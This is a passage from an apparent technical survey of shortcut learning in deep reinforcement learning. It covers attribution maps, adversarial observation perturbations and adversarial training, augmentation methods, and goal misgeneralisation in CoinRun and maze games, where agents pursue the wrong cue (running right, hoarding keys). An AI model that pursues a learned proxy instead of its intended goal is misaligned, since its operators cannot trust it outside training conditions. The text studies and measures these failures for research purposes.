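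In the main test, PPO agents trained on 15 unmodified games for 10 million steps, with three random seeds (separate training runs that differ only in their random choices). Each trained policy then played every modification ten times. Performance fell on most of the modified games. On several games, policies that played from pixels failed when the images of objects were replaced, even though the rules stayed the same.

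This supports the earlier findings with a new set of changes, but the combined results are hard to interpret as a measure of shortcuts. Some modifications change the scoring rules. One Freeway option subtracts a point when the chicken comes too close to a car, and one in Kangaroo penalises punching monkeys. A policy that behaves as before will score less under either rule, whether or not it uses a spurious feature. Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting visual, dynamic and reward changes separately. Even a small modification can combine two changes. Their example replaces Kangaroo's coconuts with slightly larger fireballs. If the policy then gets hit more often, either the new appearance or the new size could be the cause.

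The scoring adds to the difficulty in two ways. The paper treats an average absolute change well above zero as evidence of consistent collapse. But absolute change ignores whether scores rose or fell and can never be negative, so ordinary variation between runs also pushes its average above zero. The signed results are better evidence. The relative measure also becomes unstable when a policy has barely learned the original game, because the denominator is then close to zero. This is a risk with Montezuma's Revenge, one of the 15 games, because standard algorithms struggle to find any reward in it.

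JAXtari's practical advantage is its speed. The tests on modified games took two hours of processor time in total, compared with 180 hours for the main training runs. Training for 100 million steps on a single graphics processor, with many copies of a game running in parallel, took an average of 32 minutes from pixels and 8 minutes from object descriptions. The paper gives two figures for the longest object-based run, 12 minutes and nearly 17 minutes.

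At these speeds, a researcher could find a shortcut, retrain on a modified game and test the new policy within a day. Delfosse and colleagues suggest such uses but don't report any. They trained all their policies, including those in the appendices, on the original rules and graphics, so their experiments measure the problem but don't test whether training on the modified games would fix it.

### Tracing an output back to objects

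An intervention test requires an idea of what to change, and attribution can suggest candidates. It takes one output of the network, such as the score for jumping, and divides the credit for it among the parts of the input or of an internal layer.

The simplest kind of attribution uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. The gradient can miss an important input whose effect has levelled off. Suppose an output equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 3$, the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

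Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, often all zeros, to the actual values. If $a$ contains the activations of a hidden layer, $a^0$ is the baseline and $F$ is the output, the attribution to activation $i$ is

$$A_i=(a_i-a_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\big(a^0+t(a-a^0)\big)\,dt$$

In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the average is 1/3 and the attribution is $3\times1/3=1$, which is how much $x$ raised the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline.

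A hidden layer of an image network may contain dozens of channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern at every position on the screen. To make the result readable, researchers can group the channels by non-negative matrix factorisation. They record the layer's activations on a few thousand observations and arrange them in a matrix $X$, with one row for each screen position in each observation and one column for each channel. They then look for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

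$$X\approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ describes a group of channels that tend to be active together, and $W$ records how strongly each group is active at each position. A person looks at the parts of the images where a group is most active and names the group, such as "coin" or "enemy moving right". Combining the groups with the attributions produces a map showing, for example, that a coin raises the network's predicted reward and a nearby enemy lowers it.

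Researchers have applied this to a policy trained on a very large number of CoinRun levels, which also contain enemies and spinning saws. The method explained some of the policy's rare failures. In one, an enemy briefly hid a saw, and the policy, which had no memory, jumped too far and hit the saw. The method also found a mistake that nobody would have thought to test for. The predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the network mistook it for a coin.

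An importance map shows that an object influences a policy's output, but not which information about the object the policy uses. In Pong, importance maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which seems sensible. Blüml and colleagues point out that such a policy may still be estimating the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. It could use the ball only to judge when to act, and the map would look much the same.

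Attributions also depend on which of the network's outputs they explain. A coin may raise the predicted reward in CoinRun because it marks the end of the level, even if the agent doesn't steer towards coins and would run past one placed elsewhere. A researcher who wants to know why the agent jumped therefore needs an attribution for the jump action rather than for the predicted reward.

The groups may also be incomplete. The CoinRun researchers edited the weights to disable the saw detector they had identified, but they could reduce the policy's ability to detect saws by only about half without harming its other abilities, so it must have had other ways to detect them. Someone who removed that feature and checked the map again could easily conclude, wrongly, that the policy no longer relied on detecting saws.

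The maps were also harder to read when the policy had trained on fewer levels. With 100,000 training levels, policies completed about 99% of new levels, and two researchers judged between 70% and 96% of the features interpretable. With 100 levels, policies completed only 62% to 64% of new levels, and the researchers judged 15% or fewer of the features interpretable in three of four ratings and 52.5% in the fourth. These ratings were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a policy had trained on. Still, attribution seems to work best on policies that already generalise, which need repair least.

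### Searching for the directions that change a decision

Intervention tests and maps of named objects both depend on features that people can recognise, so they are of little use for detecting the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) offers a method called robustness analysis via non-Lipschitz directions (RA-NLD), which doesn't require a person to name the feature first. A function is Lipschitz if there is a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. RA-NLD looks for directions in which the policy's decisions change unusually fast.

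The method applies to policies that estimate a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action and choose the highest. Let $a^*(s)$ be the chosen action in state $s$, where "state" here means the image that the policy receives. The values become probabilities through the softmax function, which gives higher-valued actions a higher probability. RA-NLD then asks how a small change to the image, from $s$ to $s_g$, would affect the probability of the original choice:

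$$J(s,s_g)=-\log\pi\big(s_g,a^*(s)\big)$$

The gradient of $J$ at $s_g=s$ is the direction in which a small change to the pixels most quickly lowers that probability. Call it $g(s)$. It describes a weakness in a single image, and the aim is to find one that recurs throughout the game. The algorithm therefore runs the policy, computes $g$ for each of the $n$ images in the set $S$ that it encounters, and combines them in a matrix:

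$$\mathcal{L}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g(s_i)\,g(s_i)^{\top}$$

The result, $\mathcal{G}_S$, is the eigenvector of $\mathcal{L}(S)$ with the largest eigenvalue. It has the largest average squared dot product with the individual gradients of any unit vector. It has one entry per pixel, so a researcher can display it as an image.

A small example with invented numbers shows why the method squares the overlaps. Suppose that an image has only two pixels and the gradients in three states are $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The policy is clearly most sensitive to the first pixel. A simple average would cancel the first two gradients and leave $(0,1/3)$, which points to the wrong pixel. The matrix is instead

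$$\mathcal{L}(S)=\frac{1}{3}\begin{bmatrix}8&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

and its leading eigenvector is $(1,0)$, the first pixel.

To compare two runs of a policy, Korkmaz defines the feature correlation quotient. Let $u$ be the most sensitive direction from the second run, $S'$, and let $\lambda_1$ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix from the first run, $S$. The quotient is then

$$\Lambda(S',S)=\frac{u^{\top}\mathcal{L}(S)\,u}{\lambda_1}$$

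This quotient measures how sensitive the policy was to $u$ in the first run, as a fraction of the maximum. It lies between 0 and 1. If the second run in the example pointed to the second pixel, the quotient would be $(1/3)/(8/3)=0.125$.

Two runs of the same policy on the same game differ by chance, so the quotient must be compared with a baseline. Korkmaz first compared two ordinary runs to get this baseline, then compared an ordinary run with runs in which one of four standard attacks slightly altered the images to mislead the policy.

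| Game | Two ordinary runs | Ordinary run and attacked runs, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| Bank Heist | 0.84 | 0.17 to 0.34 |
| Road Runner | 0.77 | 0.16 to 0.54 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 to 0.34 |

In Bank Heist, every attack moved the policy's main sensitivity far more than chance did. In Pong, the baseline quotient from two ordinary runs is only 0.49, so a quotient of 0.34 is a smaller change than it might appear.

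RA-NLD is useful for repairing a policy mainly because it can reveal a sensitivity nobody suspected, including one too faint to see. It also needs no editable version of the game. But it doesn't show whether the sensitivity is a fault. A good Pong policy should change its action when the ball moves, so the pixels around the ball ought to matter. The method also measures changes in the chosen action, not their effect on the score, and some of those changes may be harmless.

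The gradient also describes only very small changes, so it may reveal little about what happens when a whole car turns black or an opponent disappears. Because the algorithm reports only the leading direction, it can miss a second shortcut that is nearly as strong.

The quotient has a similar limitation as a check on a repair. If it falls after retraining, the policy's main sensitivity has moved, but perhaps to another bad feature. Korkmaz found that policies trained to resist adversarial perturbations still had sensitive directions, which differed from those of ordinarily trained policies. When the game has changed, the policy also visits different situations, which can lower the quotient even if the network is the same.

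If the image of $\mathcal{G}_S$ is concentrated on something recognisable, such as the score display, a researcher can run an intervention test by changing the display and checking whether the policy plays differently. If the pattern is spread thinly across the screen, there is no object to delete or recolour, so the remaining way to change the environment is to vary the images themselves during training.

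## Varying how observations look during training

If a wall has a different colour in every training episode, a policy can't learn to rely on that colour when choosing actions. To discourage such shortcuts, researchers vary how a game or simulated scene looks during training without changing its rules or rewards. They can vary the appearance at random or search for the small change that would most harm the policy's performance.

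### Domain randomisation

Training a robot in simulation is cheaper and safer than training it in a laboratory, but simulated images differ from camera images, and a network may rely on details that only the simulator produces. One response is to make the simulator more realistic. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, instead varied the training images in unrealistic ways, so that a real photograph might fall within the range the network could handle.

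The network was an object detector, not a policy, and estimated the position of an object on a table from one camera image. For every training image, the simulator gave the table, the floor, the robot and all the objects new textures, which were plain colours, gradients or checkerboards. It also changed the lights, shifted the camera by a few centimetres and added up to ten distractor objects to the table. Since any object could have any colour, the network could recognise its target only by size and shape.

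*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses the idea as an average loss. Let $x$ be the relevant properties of a scene, such as an object's position, and $e$ the irrelevant ones, such as its texture. Together they produce an image $o(x,e)$ with a correct answer $y$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DR}}=\mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y|x,e}\big[\ell(o(x,e),y)\big]$$

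where $\ell$ is the network's error on that image. If the simulator draws $e$ independently of $x$, and $y$ doesn't depend on $e$, then texture carries no information about the answer and the network gains nothing by using it. This is decorrelation in every training case. In the earlier Pong calculation, the weight on the paddle fell to zero only under that condition.

The detectors that Tobin and colleagues trained entirely in simulation located real objects in 480 webcam images to within about 1.5 cm on average. Their error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so they still depended to some extent on how the simulator rendered images. With 10,000 training images, accuracy dropped sharply when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 different textures.

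Tobin and colleagues then removed one kind of variation at a time. Training without distractor objects raised the average error on real images of a single object only slightly, from 1.3 to 1.5 cm. When the real table also held other objects, it raised the error from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Varying the textures, lights and camera as much as before did not teach the network to ignore extra objects.

### Altering the image instead of the scene

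Image augmentation alters the finished image before the network receives it, so unlike domain randomisation, it doesn't require a simulator that researchers can edit. Two early methods for reinforcement learning, RAD and DrQ, mainly used mild alterations. RAD crops the image at random, and DrQ shifts it by a few pixels. Both help a policy learn from less experience, but *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) notes that such small changes do little for performance in environments that look different from those used in training.

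Lee and colleagues introduced a stronger alteration called random convolution, which passes the image through a small network layer with random weights. Each new pixel is a weighted mixture of the colours in a small neighbourhood of the old image. Colours and fine textures change, while objects mostly keep their shapes and positions. Because the same weights apply everywhere, two patches that looked alike will usually still look alike.

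Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, added random overlay, which blends the observation $o$ with an unrelated photograph $\varepsilon$:

$$t(o)=(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,\varepsilon$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and drew the photographs from a collection of 1.8 million scenes. The policy's observations therefore showed the robot or pole through a half-transparent picture of, say, a kitchen or a street.

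An alteration is safe only if it leaves the value of every action unchanged. If $\tau(s,\nu)$ is the altered version of observation $s$, with $\nu$ standing for the random choices, the condition is

$$Q(s,a)=Q(\tau(s,\nu),a)$$

for every observation, action and choice of $\nu$. This is the requirement for a task-preserving change, applied to single images. Whether an alteration meets it depends on the task. Random convolution would be harmless in Freeway, where a car's colour doesn't matter. In a version of the Frozen T-Maze drawn in colour, it could make the green and purple signals indistinguishable, and the policy would lose the one feature it needs.

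### Why strong augmentation can destabilise learning

In image classification, augmentation is simple because the correct label is fixed. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat after someone changes its colours. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms have no fixed label. They train the network to predict a target that comes partly from a slowly updated copy of itself:

$$q=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_\psi(s',a')$$

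Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next observation, and $\psi$ are the weights of the slow copy. The network, with weights $\theta$, learns by reducing the squared difference between $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and $q$.

Earlier methods altered both $s$ and $s'$, so the training target could change even when the game state did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the slow copy assigns the unaltered next image a value of 10. The target is then 10.9. If the copy assigns 7 to one altered version of that image and 12 to another, the targets are 7.93 and 12.88.

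With fixed labels, noise like this would tend to average out. Here, the network's errors on altered images enter the targets, the network learns from those targets, and the errors then carry over into the slow copy. In robot control, the actions are continuous, so the algorithm can't compare all of them and relies on the policy to choose $a'$. If the altered image leads the policy to choose a poor action, that also makes the target wrong.

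Hansen and colleagues proposed a method called SVEA, which always computes the target from the plain image and trains the network on both versions of the current one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SVEA}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-q\big)^2+\beta\big(Q_\theta(\tau(s,\nu),a)-q\big)^2\Big]$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 0.5 in most experiments. The loss includes plain images because a network trained only on heavily altered ones may fail to learn even the original task. The part of the network that chooses actions trains only on plain images, but it shares its early layers with the part that estimates values, and those layers have to work for altered images too. Any robustness in the policy's choices comes indirectly through these shared layers, because no term in the loss requires the same action for the plain and altered versions of an image.

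Hansen and colleagues measured higher variance in the targets when DrQ altered them than under SVEA. Across six alterations and five tasks, SVEA needed less experience to learn than DrQ in 27 of 30 cases. DrQ can also reduce this variance by averaging over several altered copies of each image, but it then took about six times as long as SVEA to reach the same efficiency.

They also tested the two changes separately on one task where a simulated two-legged figure has to walk. They used random convolution as the alteration, and the last column gives scores in environments with random colours.

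| Current image | Next image, used for the target | Training score | Random-colour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and altered | Plain (SVEA) | 833 | 760 |
| Plain and altered | Altered | 872 | 605 |
| Altered only | Plain | 596 | 569 |
| Altered only | Altered | 560 | 569 |

Adding plain images to the loss raised the training score by more than 200 points with either kind of target. Altering the target hardly affected the training score, which was slightly higher with the altered target when the loss included both kinds of image. The random-colour score fell from 760 to 605 with the altered target, but the standard deviation between runs was nearly 150 in both cases. In this task, at least, mixing the images seems to have helped training more than the plain target did.

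### Scores on new colours and backgrounds

The walking task belongs to the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which Hansen and Wang built to measure this kind of robustness. A policy trains in one environment with a fixed appearance and is then tested, without further training, on versions with random colours or video backgrounds. The physics and rewards stay the same, so each version tests an intervention on appearance. The highest possible score is 1,000.

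Hansen and Wang's own method, SODA, uses only plain images for reinforcement learning. A separate loss trains the shared early layers so that their encoding of an altered image predicts the encoding of the plain one. The table shows published scores from 2020 and 2021, averaged over the benchmark's five tasks.

| Method | Alteration | Random colours | Video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | Crop | 568 | 521 |
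| DrQ | Shift | 603 | 578 |
| SODA | Random convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA | Random overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA | Random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA | Random overlay | 889 | 848 |

With random convolution, SODA scored nearly 250 points more than DrQ on random colours but about the same on videos. Hansen and Wang suggest that random convolution varies too few things. For example, it doesn't change the colour of one part of the image and leave the rest alone, as a video does. Overlay changes different parts of the image in different ways, and policies trained with it did well on both tests.

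The choice of alteration mattered even without a stabilising method. When Hansen and Wang trained policies directly on altered images, the average score on videos was 277 with random convolution and 743 with overlay. SODA raised the overlay score to 810 and SVEA raised it to 848, both smaller gains than that from using overlay instead of random convolution.

Overlay also shows that training images don't have to resemble the test images. A robot seen through a photograph of a street looks very different from a robot in front of a plain purple wall, yet overlay did almost as well as random convolution when tested on random colours. In both cases, the background doesn't indicate the right action.

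The video scores come from the easier of the benchmark's two video tests, which replaces only the sky. The harder test replaces the entire background, including the floor. RAD's score on the walking task was 606 with a new sky and 56 with a new background. A policy may use the floor to judge where its feet are, so some of this drop could come from missing information as well as from reliance on spurious features.

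These differences may not show up in training scores. Hansen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment with vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of small patches. In training, DrQ scored 920 and SVEA with random convolution scored 918, but with random colours DrQ scored 94 and SVEA scored 877.

### Generated sprites and noise in CoinRun

A policy that scores well with new colours may still be using a shortcut that works despite the colour change. An experiment on CoinRun suggests how this can happen. Researchers who had mapped which objects affect a CoinRun policy's predictions also used feature visualisation to study what individual parts of the network respond to. This method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image strongly activates a chosen part of the network. For networks that classify photographs, it often produces recognisable textures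 or parts of objects. For the CoinRun policy, it produced only shapeless clouds of colour, except in the first layer.

The researchers thought the game's narrow range of images might be responsible, since CoinRun draws its coins, saws and enemies from a small set of pictures, or sprites. They retrained the policy on a version with computer-generated sprites. They also added noise to the images, either independently for each pixel or in patches, and briefly tried adversarial training. None of this noticeably improved the visualisations.

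Their explanation is that playing CoinRun doesn't require much visual detail. Even with the new sprites and the noise, a policy could probably recognise objects by a few small pixel patterns. A network that detects a saw this way doesn't need to represent the saw's whole shape.

This evidence is indirect, because poor visualisations don't prove that a policy relies on shortcuts, and the experiment measured image quality, not whether the policy performed better with unfamiliar sprites. Still, random variation does have the limit that the explanation describes. It keeps the shortcuts it breaks from earning reward, but it doesn't steer the network towards the features that a person would use. If a simpler rule still works across all the varied images, the network can learn that rule.

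### Training against the worst small change

Random variation is especially poor at removing non-robust features in the narrow sense, the faint patterns that people can't see. A single game image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 values. If a policy is sensitive to one particular pattern across them, a random perturbation typically has only about $1/\sqrt{7056}=1/84$ of its length in that direction, so training on random noise does little to reduce that sensitivity.

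Adversarial training looks for the harmful direction deliberately. In the version that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, an opponent $\nu$ can change each observation by a small amount before the policy receives it. The game itself continues from the true state. The aim is to find the policy that does best against its worst opponent:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\,|\,\nu(s_t)),\quad \nu(s_t)\in D_\epsilon(s_t)$$

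The set $D_\epsilon(s)$ contains every image that differs from $s$ by no more than the bound $\epsilon$.

Solving this exactly would be very expensive, so the algorithm SA-DDQN adds a penalty to the ordinary loss of a deep Q-network. Let $a_s$ be the action that the policy prefers in the unaltered image $s$, $b$ any other action, and $u$ any image within the bound. The penalty, as Korkmaz describes it, is

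$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_s\ \max_{u\in D_\epsilon(s),\;b\neq a_s}\big[Q_\theta(u,b)-Q_\theta(u,a_s)\big]$$

For each image, the algorithm looks for the permitted change that gives some other action the largest advantage over the original choice. Suppose a Freeway policy assigns a value of 5.0 to moving up and 4.8 to waiting, and the worst permitted change shifts these values to 4.7 and 4.9. The term is then 0.2, and the opponent can make the chicken wait. Training reduces the term, and once it is negative, no permitted change can reverse the decision in that state.

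### Sensitivities that survive adversarial training

In the 2022 study of shared sensitive directions, Korkmaz tested whether adversarial training removes the weaknesses of ordinary policies. Korkmaz took a direction from a single image seen by an ordinary policy and added it to every image that an adversarially trained policy received. The harm was measured on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means a score as bad as always choosing the worst action.

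| Game | Random noise of the same size | Direction from the same game | Direction from a different game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Bank Heist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The direction harmed performance in all three games, even though it came from another network and, in the last column, from another game. In Pong, it completely ruined the adversarially trained policy's performance. Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training leaves policies with non-robust features similar to those of ordinary policies.

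However, the test doesn't show that the training failed at its goal. Korkmaz chose a perturbation size at which random noise did little harm, and this size may exceed the bound $\epsilon$ that the policies trained against. The training may also have helped in Road Runner, where directions from a single image lowered the performance of ordinary policies by between 0.65 and 0.96, depending on how Korkmaz computed them, and that of the adversarially trained policy by 0.40. In Pong, both kinds of policy lost all of their performance.

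The later study, from 2024, seems to support the opposite conclusion, because RA-NLD identified different sensitive directions in adversarially trained policies than in ordinary ones. Korkmaz also found that the adversarially trained policies' sensitivity was concentrated in smaller areas of the screen. In Road Runner and Freeway, it varied more from one moment to the next, with sharper peaks.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the 2022 paper that the two kinds of policy share "the exact same high-sensitivity directions". The measurements themselves are compatible, because the earlier experiment tested whether a direction that harms an ordinary policy also harms an adversarially trained one, while the later experiment measured which direction each policy is most sensitive to. Adversarial training could create a new main weakness without removing the old one. In both studies, some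 sensitivity to faint patterns survives adversarial training.

Adversarial training may also do little against changes that people consider mild. Citing earlier work, Korkmaz reports that slight rotation, blurring or a change in brightness can harm policies more than adversarial perturbations do, and that adversarially trained policies are more vulnerable to such changes. One likely reason is that the bound used in adversarial training allows each pixel only a tiny change. A slight rotation that moves the edge of a paddle by a pixel or so is barely noticeable to a person, but it may switch the pixels along that edge from black to white, which far exceeds the bound.

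### An onion on the counter

Adversarial training brings some robustness, even against changes it wasn't designed for. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) tested adversarial training in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. One policy controls both cooks. Before the game starts, an opponent can make up to three small changes to the kitchen, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. Each of these situations could also arise in normal play.

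The opponent can't play out a full game for every combination of objects, so it uses the network's gradient to estimate how much each object would reduce the probability of the policy's usual actions, and combines the objects with the largest effects. It leaves out objects that the policy has often encountered in those places during its own games. Even randomly placed objects did more harm when Wang and Liu left out the familiar ones.

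Wang and Liu compared four kinds of training, and the table averages the published scores over six kitchen layouts. The first row is ordinary training with additional practice. The second is RADIAL, an adversarial method that, like SA-DDQN, protects against small changes to the observation. The third is training from scratch on a mixture of starting kitchens. The fourth is their own method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), which continues training an existing policy.

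| Training | Normal kitchen | Randomly placed objects | Objects placed by the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra practice | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

RADIAL more than doubled the average score against the opponent, although it did worse than ordinary training in one of the six layouts. It also reduced the score in the normal kitchen by a third. Varying the starting kitchen gave far more protection and barely lowered that score.

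The difference makes sense given what each method varied. RADIAL allowed each number in the observation to change by at most 1/255, a bound that suits the brightness of a pixel. But in these experiments the policy received a grid of numbers describing which objects were where, and placing an onion on an empty counter presumably changes some of those numbers by much more than 1/255. RADIAL therefore trained the policy to ignore tiny changes that never occur in a kitchen, while the varied starting kitchens included onions on counters.

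Some objects in the altered kitchens disrupt a policy so badly that it earns no reward and has nothing to learn from. BAT therefore first trains the policy to imitate its own earlier choices, so that it acts in the altered kitchens roughly as it did in the normal one and can earn some reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning then continues on a mixture of normal and altered kitchens. Even after BAT, the opponent's choices did more harm than random ones, so the policy still had weaknesses that the training kitchens hadn't exposed.

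Wang and Liu changed the state of the game as well as its appearance, and some shortcuts can only be removed by changing the state. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so a policy can use the paddle to estimate where the ball is. A researcher could recolour the paddle in every game, blend photographs into the screen and add worst-case noise within a small bound, but the paddle would still follow the ball. A policy that learned to find the paddle in any colour could keep using it to estimate the ball's position, perhaps more reliably than before. To make the paddle uninformative, the researcher has to change how it moves.

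## Varying the situations a policy is trained on

Making the opponent's paddle move independently of the ball changes what happens in Pong, not just how it looks. Researchers can also generate more levels, move the goal, or separate things that always occur together, while keeping the task the same. Such changes can break a correlation that new colours and backgrounds leave intact, but only if the correlation fails in some of the new situations.

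### More levels

CoinRun is convenient for testing this because a program generates its levels. A number called a seed fully determines each level, so researchers can choose exactly how many levels a policy trains on. In the original design, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the coin is the only source of reward, and hitting any obstacle kills the agent.

The study that mapped the features of CoinRun policies varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000. The researchers trained two policies at each setting and tested each on 10,000 samples of unseen levels. Two of them then rated how interpretable eight features of each policy were. The last column below averages the four ratings at each setting.

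| Training levels | New levels completed, by each policy | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62%, 64% | 20% |
| 300 | 67%, 68% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90%, 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 98%, 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99%, 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99%, 99% | 84% |

Every policy completed more than 99% of its own training levels, and the policies trained on only 100 levels had the highest completion rate. Their training scores did not indicate that they would fail more than a third of new levels.

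When the agent was trained on 100 levels, the predicted chance of success rose smoothly as it moved through a level, and the features behind the prediction responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. The researchers suspected that the network had memorised how many steps remained in each level. Such memorisation resembles the Sonic policy's use of the timer, and it becomes harder as the number of levels grows.

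The researchers proposed a diversity hypothesis to explain the ratings. Under this hypothesis, people can usually make sense of a network's features at a given level of abstraction, such as whole objects or small visual patterns, only if the training data vary enough at that level. Without enough variety, a network gains nothing from features that generalise, and features that don't generalise are hard for people to understand. The researchers also proposed that enough variety will usually produce understandable features, but they were less strict about this claim because variety can't produce a feature that the task doesn't need. CoinRun seemed to fit the hypothesis. Its levels differ in how objects are arranged, and the features people could recognise were mostly objects. The pictures of those objects hardly vary, and the network's low-level features seemed to be memorised colour patterns.

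They still considered the hypothesis highly unproven. They stopped rating features once they thought the trend was clear, which could have biased the result. Interpretability and performance on new levels also rose together, so the experiment can't show whether one causes the other.

All these levels had the coin at the right-hand end. The policy these researchers studied most closely failed only about one level in 200. When another group moved the coin, this policy ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only if it happened to bump into it. The test also used a slightly different version of the game, without the speed indicator the policy had seen in training, but the policy could still find its way to the end.

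### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this failure in their own policies and distinguished two ways a policy can fail in an unfamiliar environment. It may lose its skills and, for example, run into an enemy. Or it may keep its skills but use them to reach the wrong place, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

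Policies were trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed at a random reachable location in testing, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles on the way.

To say that a policy has the wrong goal, one needs some way to tell goal-directed behaviour from mere confusion. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. One is that it came from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other is that it came from a "device", an arbitrary rule $d$ for choosing actions:

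$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ give the prior plausibility of each goal or device. If the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small gridworld, a trajectory heading for the goal's old position had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent under this method. For a trajectory that wandered at random until it met a memorised path, the probability was 0.07. Langosco and colleagues constructed these trajectories by hand, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In CoinRun, they judged the policy's goal from its behaviour.

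A short calculation shows why thousands of varied levels didn't help. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, and $p(\theta)$ the probability of that level in training. The average advantage of seeking the coin over running to the end is

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\big[V(\pi_{\text{coin}};\theta)-V(\pi_{\text{end}};\theta)\big]$$

If the coin is at the end of every level, the two policies earn the same return everywhere. Every bracket is then zero, so the sum is zero however many levels there are. Training on new platforms and enemies improves the policy's running and jumping, but it does not favor seeking the coin over running to the end. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the levels has the coin somewhere else, and running to the end earns $L$ less on average than seeking the coin in those levels. The sum becomes $\alpha L$. If the coin gives a reward of 1 and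 an agent running to the end hits half the moved coins by accident, moving the coin in 2% of levels gives coin-seeking an advantage of only 0.01.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further. One early reader estimated from the graph that randomising 2% of levels had cut the failure rate by about two-thirds.

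Because a policy can touch the coin by accident, they also measured how often it would do so if the coin were invisible. Even policies that had never seen a moved coin missed it slightly less often than this baseline. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar comparison. Its standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. This difference may not mean that the standard agent sought the coin, since better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain it, and the agent kept moving right when it passed the coin.

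The policy may have learned more than one wrong goal. PPO trains a network with two outputs: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's prediction was much higher near the end of a level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it all 114 times that it got there. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

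### How much separation is enough

The 2% result doesn't hold in every game. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, at first keeping the cheese in the upper right corner. After training, the policy went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance in fully random mazes improved, but the policy kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

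A similar change worked better in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a policy trained with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. The layout of the games may explain the difference. A CoinRun agent passes through most of the level on its way to the right, so "go right and take the coin when you see it" works almost everywhere. But a mouse that first goes to the upper right corner may never come near cheese in the lower left.

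A policy can learn to pursue the wrong cue even when that cue doesn't match the goal perfectly. In another maze game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests bring reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth having. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen. The policy may have learned to pursue keys because they come earlier than chests and are easier to learn about.

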